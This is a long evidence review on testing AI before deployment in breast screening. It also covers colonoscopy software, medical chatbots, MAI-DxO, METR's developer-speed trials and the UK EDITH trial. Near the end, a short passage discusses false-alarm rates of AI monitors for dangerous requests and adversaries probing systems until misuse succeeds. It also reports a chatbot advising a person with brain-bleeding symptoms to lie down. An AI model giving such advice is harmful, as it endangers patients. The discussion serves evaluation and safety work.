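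Few studies have timed radiologists during live screening. PRAIM timed them, but only when they used the AI viewer. Eisemann and colleagues report a median reading time of 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds for those without a tag and 99 seconds for the rare examinations with a safety-net alert.

The means were much higher than the medians, at 39 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds for the others, so a minority of examinations must have taken far longer than the typical one. The researchers could not time the control group, and mammograms that the software tags as normal are probably quick to read anyway, so the difference between 16 and 30 seconds doesn't show how much time the tag saved.

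Estimates of reading time also vary widely. Kelly and colleagues used 25 seconds, de Vries and colleagues cite an average of 59, and MASAI's estimate of time saved was based on 72. A programme would need to time its own readers before converting a percentage reduction in workload into hours saved. According to Nicholls, Dembrower reports that AI has eased the load at the Stockholm hospital, where radiologists had been working evenings and weekends to clear queues.

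### The threshold determines most of the saving

How a programme chooses to use the AI determines most of the reduction in readings. Replacing one of two readers roughly halves the readings, however good the software is. With triage, the reduction depends on how many mammograms score below the threshold. In MASAI, which used triage, readings fell by 44%.

PRAIM's hypothetical saving of 56.7% also results from the software's calibration. The manufacturer had used past German mammograms to set the software to tag about 60% as normal, and the saving is the share it tagged as normal in the study. With a lower threshold for suspicion, it would have tagged fewer as normal and the saving would have been smaller. The informative results are the number of cancers the programme would find and the number of women it would recall at the threshold that produces the saving.

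GEMINI, the Scottish study, simulated a stricter threshold, which reduced the extra reviews from 1,345 to 896, the recalls from 55 to 45, and the additional cancers found from 11 to 10. Finding the eleventh cancer therefore took 449 more reviews and ten more recalls. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading, so a programme might well decide that finding it was worth the effort.

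Triage also changes the mix of mammograms that radiologists read. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half of all mammograms from human reading would double the share with cancer among the rest, from about 0.4% to 0.8% in North America. He also noted that people looking for something miss it more often when it is rarer. In MASAI, radiologists found only about one cancer for every 5,000 mammograms that the AI scored 1 to 7. Reading those mammograms is the most monotonous part of the job, and the low score gives radiologists another reason to expect no cancer.

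### Loss of skill

Radiologists who rely on AI might become worse at reading without it. The main evidence that this can happen to doctors comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The study included only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

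Nineteen experienced doctors performed these 1,443 procedures. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction of AI (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The review treats this as an early signal and criticises the study's design. The study did not randomise the doctors or the periods, so a change in the patients, the season or a longer trend could explain some or all of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. Even if the effect is real, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to the system alerting them, rather than lost any ability. That habit might be easier to reverse.

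No comparable study exists in breast screening. The review's search, last updated in August 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study in any field, the Polish one. MASAI offers a very rough check for skill loss, because the same radiologists read mammograms with and without AI for more than a year and a half. In the control group, they found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the first part of the trial and about 4.6 per 1,000 in the remainder, as calculated from the published counts. The later figure is based on only 59 cancers, so chance could easily explain the difference.

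Trainees risk never developing the skill at all. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents graded mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI. They changed grades for various reasons, sometimes because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology argues in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that it isn't enough for trainees to agree to use the tool.

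## Trials of AI outside breast screening

Researchers have measured both the benchmark accuracy of AI and its effects in use in several fields, including mammography. The few cases described here were picked for contrast, and include systems that did well on tests and brought benefits in use as well as systems that did well on tests but didn't. They can't show how often accurate systems fail to bring benefits, because that would take a sample of systems chosen before anyone knew the results.

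### Finding polyps during colonoscopy

Colonoscopy is the closest parallel to breast screening. Doctors use it to find and remove small growths called polyps before any can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the live video from the camera and marks possible polyps. Trials usually report the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous polyp.

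Computer-assisted detection software for colonoscopy has been tested in far more randomised trials than mammography AI. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues) cites a review of 44 trials with more than 30,000 patients. The detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it.

Individual trials vary a lot around that average. In one by Repici and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the rate was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, where all ten examiners had more than ten years' experience, the rates were 34.5% with the software and 32.9% without it, a difference chance could easily explain. The product may matter too. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based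 Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* reports relative gains of 15% to 26% for the three products with the firmest evidence.

The gain has also held up in routine care. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at the US Veterans Health Administration (VA). The VA gave the software to 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 others. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The net gain was about five percentage points, even though some doctors did not always use the software. The VA has since decided to buy it for all its facilities.

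### More polyps, but perhaps not fewer cancers

Most of the extra polyps found with computer assistance are tiny. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 1,356 patients at four Taiwanese hospitals. Doctors found an average of 1.41 adenomas per patient with the software and 1.20 without it. About three-quarters of the difference came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, was almost the same, at 0.26 per patient with the software and 0.24 without it. Yet 10.4% of patients in the software group qualified for a repeat colonoscopy in three to five years, compared with 7.2% in the other group.

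The main reason to expect AI to reduce bowel cancer is that patients of doctors with high detection rates are less likely to develop it later. Hsu and colleagues cite a 3% lower risk for each percentage-point increase in detection rate. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), guidance from NICE, which advises the NHS on new technology, reports clinical experts' objection that this relationship dates from before AI. Doctors then probably raised their rates through better technique, which exposes more of the bowel wall, whereas software can only mark what the camera already shows. One expert also told NICE that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 millimetres turn into cancer.

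The objection is strong but doesn't rule out a benefit. In the pooled trials, doctors found advanced growths in 12.7% of patients when they used the software and 11.5% when they didn't, so it probably helps them find some of the dangerous ones. The VA study found no significant difference in the number of cancers detected, but that is weak evidence about prevention, which works by removing adenomas years before they turn into cancer. The study also had no data on polyp size.

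None of the 44 trials measured later cancers or deaths, so the guideline panels relied on a computer model of 100,000 people.

| Per 10,000 people over 10 years | Without software | With software | Difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

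On these estimates, about 58 more people would need follow-up for each cancer prevented. The extra follow-up is close to certain, but there may be no benefit. The model also depends on a link between detection rates and cancer that was taken from observational data on doctors and that NICE's experts question.

Two panels reviewed the same trials and the same model but made opposite recommendations about AI in colonoscopy. Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, suggest against routine use. Bretthauer and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, voted 13 to 6 in favour. Both panels call their recommendation weak. They disagree about whether most patients would accept more check-ups for a small and uncertain chance of avoiding cancer. According to Bretthauer and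 colleagues, neither panel had studies of patients' views on this software.

The American Gastroenterological Association's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* makes no recommendation for or against using these systems. NICE allows six products to be used for four years, provided that evidence is being gathered on outcomes such as cancers diagnosed after colonoscopy.

The software reliably helps doctors find adenomas, which is the outcome the trials measured, but *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths. MASAI, by contrast, did count interval cancers, although the result was imprecise. According to Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, a large European trial now under way should provide evidence on bowel cancer and deaths.

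### Software that screens for eye disease alone

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save sight. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for this damage without a specialist checking its readings at the clinic. The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met targets the researchers had set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration.

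The trial succeeded in showing that the software, using a preset threshold, was accurate in new patients. Autonomous software also avoids the risk of a doctor overruling a correct answer. But the trial didn't measure the effect on patients' eyesight, and any benefit still depends on patients getting to an eye clinic and being treated in time.

Thresholds don't always transfer this well. In breast imaging, Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026) planned to flag 10% of women and flagged 12.7% (*Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*), but they cite an earlier study that flagged 29% instead of the planned 14%. Sometimes the model's ranking of patients is itself poor. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using the model when outside researchers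 measured its AUC at 0.63.

### Members of the public using chatbots

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do very well on medical exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether this ability helps people at home decide what to do about their symptoms.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling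 an ambulance.

| | Cases with a relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer after using a model | under 34.5% |

The middle figure is the average of the three models' results. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who had a chatbot. There was no significant difference in how often they chose the correct course of action. People chose correctly about 43% of the time, and the models alone did so only 56.3% of the time.

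The table shows two separate losses. The first came partly from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important details. The second came at the end, when participants had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

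The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while real users succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also replaced the participants with a second language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their success on each scenario was unrelated to people's success on it.

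The failure clearly occurred in the interaction between users and chatbots, but the participants were not ill, and the data come from August to October 2024. Today's models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users would also do better. The study is therefore weak evidence about current chatbots, but better evidence that exam scores and simulated patients cannot replace testing with people.

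### Physicians with a language model

In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve physicians' scores on written cases, though their training might be expected to help them recognise which details matter and judge the model's suggestions. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 92%.

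Bean and colleagues cite a chest X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists with AI did no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone.

So even expert users can fail to benefit from a model's correct answers. Doctors make better use of AI in colonoscopy, perhaps because they can quickly check whether a spot marked on the screen is a polyp. A suggested diagnosis is harder to check, because the physician has to rethink the whole case, and one who has already settled on an answer may not bother. This explanation is a guess based on few trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* included only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, by Goh and colleagues, and it tested GPT-4, which is now an old model.

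### Microsoft's simulated patients

Newer systems have widened the gap between AI and physicians on difficult cases. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, which coordinates language models to act like a panel of doctors. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes the first version of the test, which used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with part of each case and has to ask questions and order tests to get more information, which is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam. The researchers track the cost of the tests as well as whether the diagnosis is right.

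In that version the system was right 85.5% of the time and 21 physicians averaged 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians could not use textbooks or other resources they would have at work. Microsoft's larger study, published in *Science* in October 2026, partly addressed this objection by letting the physicians use reference materials. According to the company's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, the system solved 83% of very hard cases and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%.

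These differences are large, and the fairer comparator makes them more convincing, but they measure diagnosis in simulated cases, not patient outcomes. In the simulation, every question is answered from the case file, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand the question. Such problems caused much of the loss of accuracy in Bean and colleagues' study. The very hard cases also resemble an enriched test set, since journals publish cases with a striking diagnosis. Many people who visit a clinic have nothing serious, and a system that orders an unnecessary test for each of them could do harm that this benchmark would not measure.

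The Microsoft system also worked without physicians, and Goh and colleagues' result suggests that physicians might not reach 83% with its advice.

Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and at decisions about care. Real records make the test less artificial, but doctors had already treated these patients. Like running mammography AI on past screenings, the study can't show whether anyone would have recovered sooner.

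### Software developers with AI tools

The best-known trial outside medicine tested whether AI speeds up programming. In early 2025, the research organisation METR asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from open-source projects they worked on, then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each of the 246 tasks. AI models were already scoring well on coding benchmarks, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

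Neither benchmark results nor the developers' own impressions seem to have been a reliable guide to how AI affected their speed. A coding benchmark usually tests whether a model can complete a task by itself, while METR timed skilled developers who were working on software they knew well and also had to write the prompts and check the results. Because the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed, surveys in which staff estimate how much time AI saves them may also be unreliable.

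The result has not lasted. METR (2026) describes a second experiment that began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in time per task with AI (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Late 2025, ten of the original developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

Both later intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than these figures, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

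Leaving tasks out of an experiment can hide a large speedup. Suppose a developer has three tasks that each take 20 hours by hand or 2 hours with AI, and seven that each take 5 hours either way. Using AI on all ten would cut the total from 95 hours to 41, or by 57%. If the developer keeps the three long tasks out of the experiment, the measured speedup is zero.

There is a hint of the same pattern in the tasks that stayed in the experiment. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The largest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%.

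Other problems make the measured time hard to interpret. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some developers. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. Others produced work of a different quality with AI, or chose different tasks because AI made them feasible, so a change in hours is not the same as a change in useful output.

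METR considers a real speedup likely by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025. The 19% slowdown is still a sound measurement of the tools developers had at the time, but it should not be quoted as a fact about current tools, mainly because the models tested are now old.

The second experiment also shows that a controlled trial can become harder to run once people depend on the technology. PRAIM had a related problem, because radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI. METR is considering several changes, including making experiments shorter and better paid, and assigning each developer to work either with AI on every task or without it on every task. Assigning developers this way would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but those unwilling to work without AI could still refuse to join.

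## What should be tested before an AI system is deployed

A screening programme that wants to use AI needs several kinds of test, because each can reveal problems that the others miss. Researchers can't learn from stored mammograms how radiologists will respond to a flag, or from a trial of one strategy at one hospital whether the same threshold will suit another hospital's machines. It makes sense to start with stored mammograms, because that test is the cheapest and a system that fails it can be rejected before it affects any patient.

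The World Health Organization's general scheme for medical AI has four phases of evidence, from feasibility to durability. Schiaffino and colleagues argue that only tools in the last phase, which requires continuous monitoring in use, deserve strong recommendations. Breast screening needs a more specific sequence of phases.

### Five tests, cheapest first

| Test | Question | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
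| The programme's own past mammograms | Does the AI rank cancers above normal images on every type of machine? | Poor ranking on a machine in wide use |
| Silent running in live clinics | Does the threshold work on current images? | The share of women flagged stays far from the target after recalibration |
| Supervised pilot | How do readers respond to the AI? | Readers dismiss most correct flags, or miss cancers they would find alone |
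| Randomised comparison | Are women or staff better off than with ordinary reading? | More interval cancers, or many more recalls for few extra cancers |
| Monitoring | Does the benefit last? | A change that recalibration cannot correct |

A programme should set numerical criteria for stopping before each test begins, because without them it is easy to decide afterwards that a poor result is acceptable. In the London silent run, the AI's recall rate at one service was still well above the researchers' target after an adjustment. A firm rule would have required that service to recalibrate again or stop.

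The first test needs two separate groups of women, one to set the threshold and one to measure accuracy. All of a woman's mammograms should go into the same group, since repeat images of the same breasts look alike. Follow-up should last until the next scheduled screening, so that the results include interval cancers.

In the pilot, two people would still read every mammogram, and the AI's result would be added to theirs. The pilot would show how long reviews take and whether the arbitration meetings can handle the workload. It would reveal little about missed cancers, because screening 5,000 women at the English detection rate would find about 45 cancers, and an AI that flagged 90% of them would miss four or five. The service could also ask its readers to interpret past mammograms with cancers that the AI is known to miss, as Taib and colleagues did in their eye-tracking experiment.

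A programme that copies MASAI's strategy, with similar readers and machines, can reasonably rely on MASAI's results instead of running its own randomised trial. It still needs the silent run and the pilot, because thresholds and readers' habits differ between programmes.

For monitoring, Schiaffino and colleagues suggest tracking rates of recall, biopsy and cancer detection. Problems will show up much faster in some of these than in others. Suppose a service screens 500 women a week and the AI normally flags 25 of them. Chance would usually keep the weekly count between about 15 and 35, so an equipment upgrade that doubled it to 50 would be obvious within a week or two. The same service would find about 234 cancers in a year, and a 10% drop the next year could easily be due to chance. A change in interval cancers would take even longer to detect, and none of the three suggested measures includes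 them.

A programme also has to be able to act on what it finds. If it has let half its readers go, it can't switch off the AI and return to double reading.

### What device regulators accept

Regulators do not require most of these tests before a product goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers have mostly used the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 510(k) route, which requires evidence that a product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. For software that marks and grades suspicious areas, the FDA also requires evidence that it improves readers' performance. A laboratory reader study can provide that evidence, and the review cited by Ciurescu and colleagues found that clearances for mammography AI are mostly based on such studies.

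In the European Union, diagnostic software of this kind needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation, and an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence. The manufacturer must show a clinical benefit, but the regulation defines this to include outcomes related to diagnosis, so accurate detection can count without any evidence about interval cancers or survival. The manufacturer must also keep collecting data after sale. The regulation does not generally require a randomised trial or a check of the software's threshold at each hospital.

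This division of labour is defensible. A regulator decides whether a company may sell a product, and it can't test a threshold on the machines of a hospital that hasn't bought the product yet. But buyers may mistake clearance for evidence of benefit, as seems to have happened with CAD.

### What screening bodies recommend

The UK National Screening Committee advises the four UK governments. Its role includes advising on changes to existing screening programmes, according to the *UK National Screening Committee position statement on surrogate outcomes*, published in the *BMJ* in May 2026. The committee considers deaths and illness prevented alongside harms, fairness, acceptability, feasibility and cost.

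*Experts discuss the challenges of using surrogate endpoints in cancer screening* (UK National Screening Committee, 2025) states that the outcome that matters for cancer screening is a fall in deaths from the disease, and that trials measuring it can take many years. Such a trial is close to impossible for a change in how people read mammograms. If 3 in 1,000 screened women died of breast cancer within ten years and AI prevented 5% of those deaths, a trial would need about two million women in each group to detect the difference. A decision on AI will therefore have to rest on substitute outcomes such as interval cancers and advanced tumours.

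The UK National Screening Committee's 2022 review did not support using AI. A cover note to the review, *The use of AI for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening*, suggested that a new review might be needed in one to three years because the evidence was developing.

The European Commission's panel is a little more favourable. As of July 2026, its guidelines still suggested AI support for double reading and advised against replacing double reading with one AI-supported reader. But the panel decided on these recommendations in July 2023, according to the European Commission's *Working groups*, so it could not consider MASAI's full detection results or its interval cancers. MASAI's strategy also doesn't closely match either recommendation, because most women had one reader and those with the highest scores had two. Many programmes want AI mainly to reduce the number of readings,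 but the use the panel supports doesn't reduce it.

The same European Commission guidelines favor double reading over single reading even without AI, based on evidence they rate as moderate certainty. Their caution about removing a reader is therefore better supported than their advice on AI, for which they rate the evidence as very low certainty.

In AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe*, Alexander Katalinic, a PRAIM researcher, argues that PRAIM and MASAI already justify giving up human double reading when a programme uses AI. MASAI supports this for most women, at least with the software and readers it used. PRAIM supports it less strongly because its researchers only simulated the reduction in readings.

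Schiaffino and colleagues think AI could at least partly replace one of two readers, but say nobody knows the best way to use it. They consider the evidence insufficient for a recommendation on AI in tomosynthesis, though they accept that radiologists may use it there alongside their own reading.

### The EDITH trial

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is the largest randomised comparison so far. Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of its lead researchers, was also first author on *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence*, so the trial has close links to the committee whose questions it needs to answer.

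Cambridgeshire was the first of 30 planned sites to start a large UK trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), a Xinhua report on Cambridge University's announcement of 23 November. The National Institute for Health and Care Research is paying £10 million. The trial is nominally UK-wide, but the 21 centres listed in the ISRCTN registry are all in England.

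At each centre, every clinic day is randomly assigned, with equal probability, to standard double reading, AI as the second reader, or AI triage. Women can opt out but do not learn which group they are in. In the triage group, one person reads the mammograms that the AI scores as low risk and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's result available to them. Mammograms with a very high score always go to arbitration.

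The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported in early 2025 that the trial would test five AI platforms. The trial assigns AI products to centres at random, but its registration does not list the products.

EDITH also has a set-up phase, much like the supervised pilot, to check that everything works and let staff get used to the software. According to the trial's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026), two people read each mammogram as usual during this phase and may also consider the AI's result. In the same sheet, women read that the AI is "as accurate at finding cancer in a mammogram as a human expert". This claim is about benchmark accuracy, and the trial is being run because such accuracy doesn't show whether women benefit.

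The two primary outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The detection test is a superiority test, with one extra cancer per 1,000 women as the smallest difference that matters. However, 张 reports that the NHS will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current method. A strategy that found the same number of cancers with far fewer readings could meet that condition and still fail the registered test for detection.

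EDITH's recall test requires the increase in recalls, including its margin of error, to stay within two per 1,000 women. With 220,000 women per group and about 4% of them recalled, the margin is roughly 1.2 per 1,000, so a strategy would pass only if its measured increase was below about 0.8. (This calculation ignores the grouping of women by clinic day, which would widen the margin somewhat.) MASAI's increase was about 1.5 per 1,000. A strategy with the same results in EDITH would clearly improve detection but fail the recall test, even though MASAI found nearly one extra cancer for each extra recall.

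MASAI used one AI product, one make of machine and one team of radiologists. EDITH should show whether AI reading works across many centres, and it compares triage with replacing the second reader within the same centres. It is much less able to compare AI products in live use. If five products shared the women equally, each would have about 44,000 per group, and the margin of error on a product's gain in detection would be about 1.3 cancers per 1,000 women, which is larger than the gain of one per 1,000 the researchers are looking for. Each product would also be used at only about six centres, so differences between products might be due to differences between readers.

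Towards the end of the trial, the researchers will run the competing products on the same stored mammograms to see which works best with each make of machine and in different groups of women. This will allow a fair comparison of accuracy, but it will not show how readers respond to each product.

**Staff and software failures.** EDITH will record arbitration and recall-clinic workload as well as readings, so it can show whether time saved on reading is instead spent on arbitration and recall clinics. It will also examine how readers' performance varies with the AI's threshold, the length of a reading session and the readers' experience. If the AI cannot process a mammogram, for instance because the woman has implants, two people will read it, but she will still be counted in her assigned group. The results will therefore reflect what a screening programme would get, including when the AI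 fails. The trial also aims to develop a monitoring system for a national rollout.

The primary analysis will come too early to count the interval cancers. A later analysis will include interval cancers over three years and cancers found at the next screening, which are relevant to overdiagnosis. Women who join at the end of the registered recruitment period, in November 2028, won't complete three years until late 2031. CNA reported at the launch that recruitment would take three years, in which case the last women to join would complete their three years in late 2032.

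Overdiagnosis may be the hardest gap to close, because one further round of screening may not be enough to settle it.

In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment to the trial but warns that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Do long trials judge obsolete software?

Trials can be slow. MASAI began with software from 2021 and reported its primary outcome in 2026. EDITH started in November 2026, although the BBC had expected it to start in April 2025 and its registration gave May 2026. By the time its interval cancers are known, some of the products it is testing may be several versions out of date and, if AI helps, women will have missed the benefit.

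Waiting for trial results before deploying AI could lead to enough avoidable deaths to take seriously. 张 cites an estimate that screening prevents about 1,300 deaths a year in the UK. In MASAI, sensitivity was about 9% higher with AI in relative terms. If the number of deaths prevented rose in proportion, AI would prevent about 120 more a year. This is optimistic, because some of the extra cancers may be harmless and doctors would have found others in time at the next screening. But even a quarter of that number would be a serious loss over a trial lasting several years.

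Waiting can also prevent harm, as it could have done with CAD in American clinics. It is hard to predict whether a new product will disappoint in the same way. Some women still receive AI-assisted reading during a trial, as about 440,000 will in EDITH.

Testing a reading policy instead of a software version can reduce the problem. MASAI's policy is to use two readers for the highest-scoring tenth of women and one for the rest, and to recall nearly everyone in the top 1%. This policy can be stated without naming a software version, and a newer version that ranks mammograms at least as well should fit into it. EDITH goes further by testing two policies across several products. If the results are similar across products, it becomes more plausible that the next version will also work, but if they vary a lot, nobody should assume that it will.

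A second reply is to make the rollout itself an experiment. A national programme can't install AI everywhere on the same day, so it could choose the order of the services at random. Researchers would then compare services that have started with those still waiting, using a model such as:

cancer rate = service effect + period effect + AI effect × (1 if the service uses AI, 0 if not)

The service effect accounts for permanent differences between places, and the period effect accounts for changes that affect all of them, such as new treatment rules or a pandemic. The remaining difference is the estimated effect of AI. The US Veterans Health Administration did something similar when it gave colonoscopy software to 42 randomly chosen facilities. Interval cancers suit this design because each one follows a particular mammogram that was read either with or without AI. A two-year national rollout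 would cover several times as many women as EDITH, since England's programme alone screened 2.15 million in 2024/25, according to NHS England.

A random-order rollout gives every service AI before the results on interval cancers are in, and withdrawing it could be difficult. This design therefore suits a strategy that has already done well on detection and recalls. If EDITH's first analysis is favourable, a random-order rollout would be a better next step than waiting until the 2030s or letting each service decide for itself.

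The third reply is to agree in advance how to handle updates. The FDA already lets a manufacturer submit a plan that sets out which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and changes within an authorised plan don't need a new application. A screening programme could adopt a similar plan. New software would first be tested on mammograms from a completed trial, where it would have to flag at least as many of the cancers as the old version while flagging the same share of women. It would then run alongside the old version for a few weeks, without its results being used, before replacing it. EDITH could provide the mammograms for the first test, because outside researchers and companies will be able to apply for access to them when the trial ends.

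Such a rule works for small changes. If an update adds comparison with earlier mammograms, or replaces boxes on the image with written explanations, readers may respond differently, so the programme should repeat the pilot. A new role for the AI, such as clearing women without a human reader, needs a new randomised comparison.

The objection is a better reason to make trials faster and less dependent on one software version than to skip them. Ciurescu and colleagues found no link between a study's year and the software's accuracy, so a newer version isn't necessarily better. Much of the uncertainty in the trials also concerned readers and recall decisions, which a software update may not change.

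### What carries over to general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and coding agents, also reach the public with high test scores but much less evidence about their effects. Several parts of the approach to testing AI for breast cancer screening apply directly to them.

Tests should compare using an AI system with what people would otherwise do, as Bean and colleagues' chatbot study did. Comparing chatbot users with a perfect answer, or with the model working alone, would not have shown whether people were better off with a chatbot. The study is also the best published argument for testing with real users instead of simulated ones.

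The test should measure an outcome people want for its own sake. For a coding tool, that might be the amount of working software produced per week, counting the time spent checking and repairing it. Asking users for their impressions isn't enough, because the developers in METR's study thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

Thresholds matter for any system that raises alarms. Suppose a company uses AI to look for dangerous requests, and 1 conversation in 10,000 contains one. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case it caught. The same arithmetic applies to breast screening, although cancer is much more common among screened women than dangerous requests are in this example. Testing the monitor on a set in which half the conversations are dangerous would hide the problem, just as testing a screening system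 on a set with a higher share of cancers than in real screening would.

Drift may be worse for online models than for AI in mammography. A hospital usually knows when it has installed a new version, but a company can change an online model without its users doing anything. Users also change how they work as they learn what a model can do. A trial therefore needs a fixed version or a record of every change, and monitoring has to cover how people use the model as well as the model itself.

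The analogy has serious limits. Mammography software has one task, and a screening programme can describe its use in a few sentences. People use a chatbot for legal questions, homework, company and thousands of other things, and a good result in one use is weak evidence of a good result in another. No trial can establish that a chatbot is beneficial in general, but researchers can test particular uses, preferably those that are common or where mistakes could do serious harm.

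Screening also has unusually good records. A biopsy confirms most cancers, and registries show which women were diagnosed with cancer after a negative screen. By contrast, if a chatbot gives bad advice about a contract, the user may never find out, and no registry will link the loss to the conversation. For many open-ended tasks, experts would not agree on the right answer.

METR's second experiment gives a practical reason not to rely on long randomised trials. Developers had become reluctant to work without AI, and the first experiment's result was soon out of date. But radiologists can't take a mammogram out of a screening programme just because they would prefer to read it with AI. For general-purpose tools, it may be more realistic to run short trials, or to give people in an organisation access in random order, than to keep a group without AI for years.

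Trials are also poor at finding rare but serious failures. If a system completes n independent tasks without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100,000 successful tasks, it could be as high as about 3 in 100,000, which would mean 30 failures a day for a system that handles a million tasks daily. This estimate also assumes that the tasks in the test resemble those in use. People who want to misuse a general-purpose system will keep trying new requests until one works, whereas tumours don't adapt to screening software. Finding the failures that such people could exploit requires testers who deliberately search for them, and safeguards are needed to limit the damage from any the testers miss.
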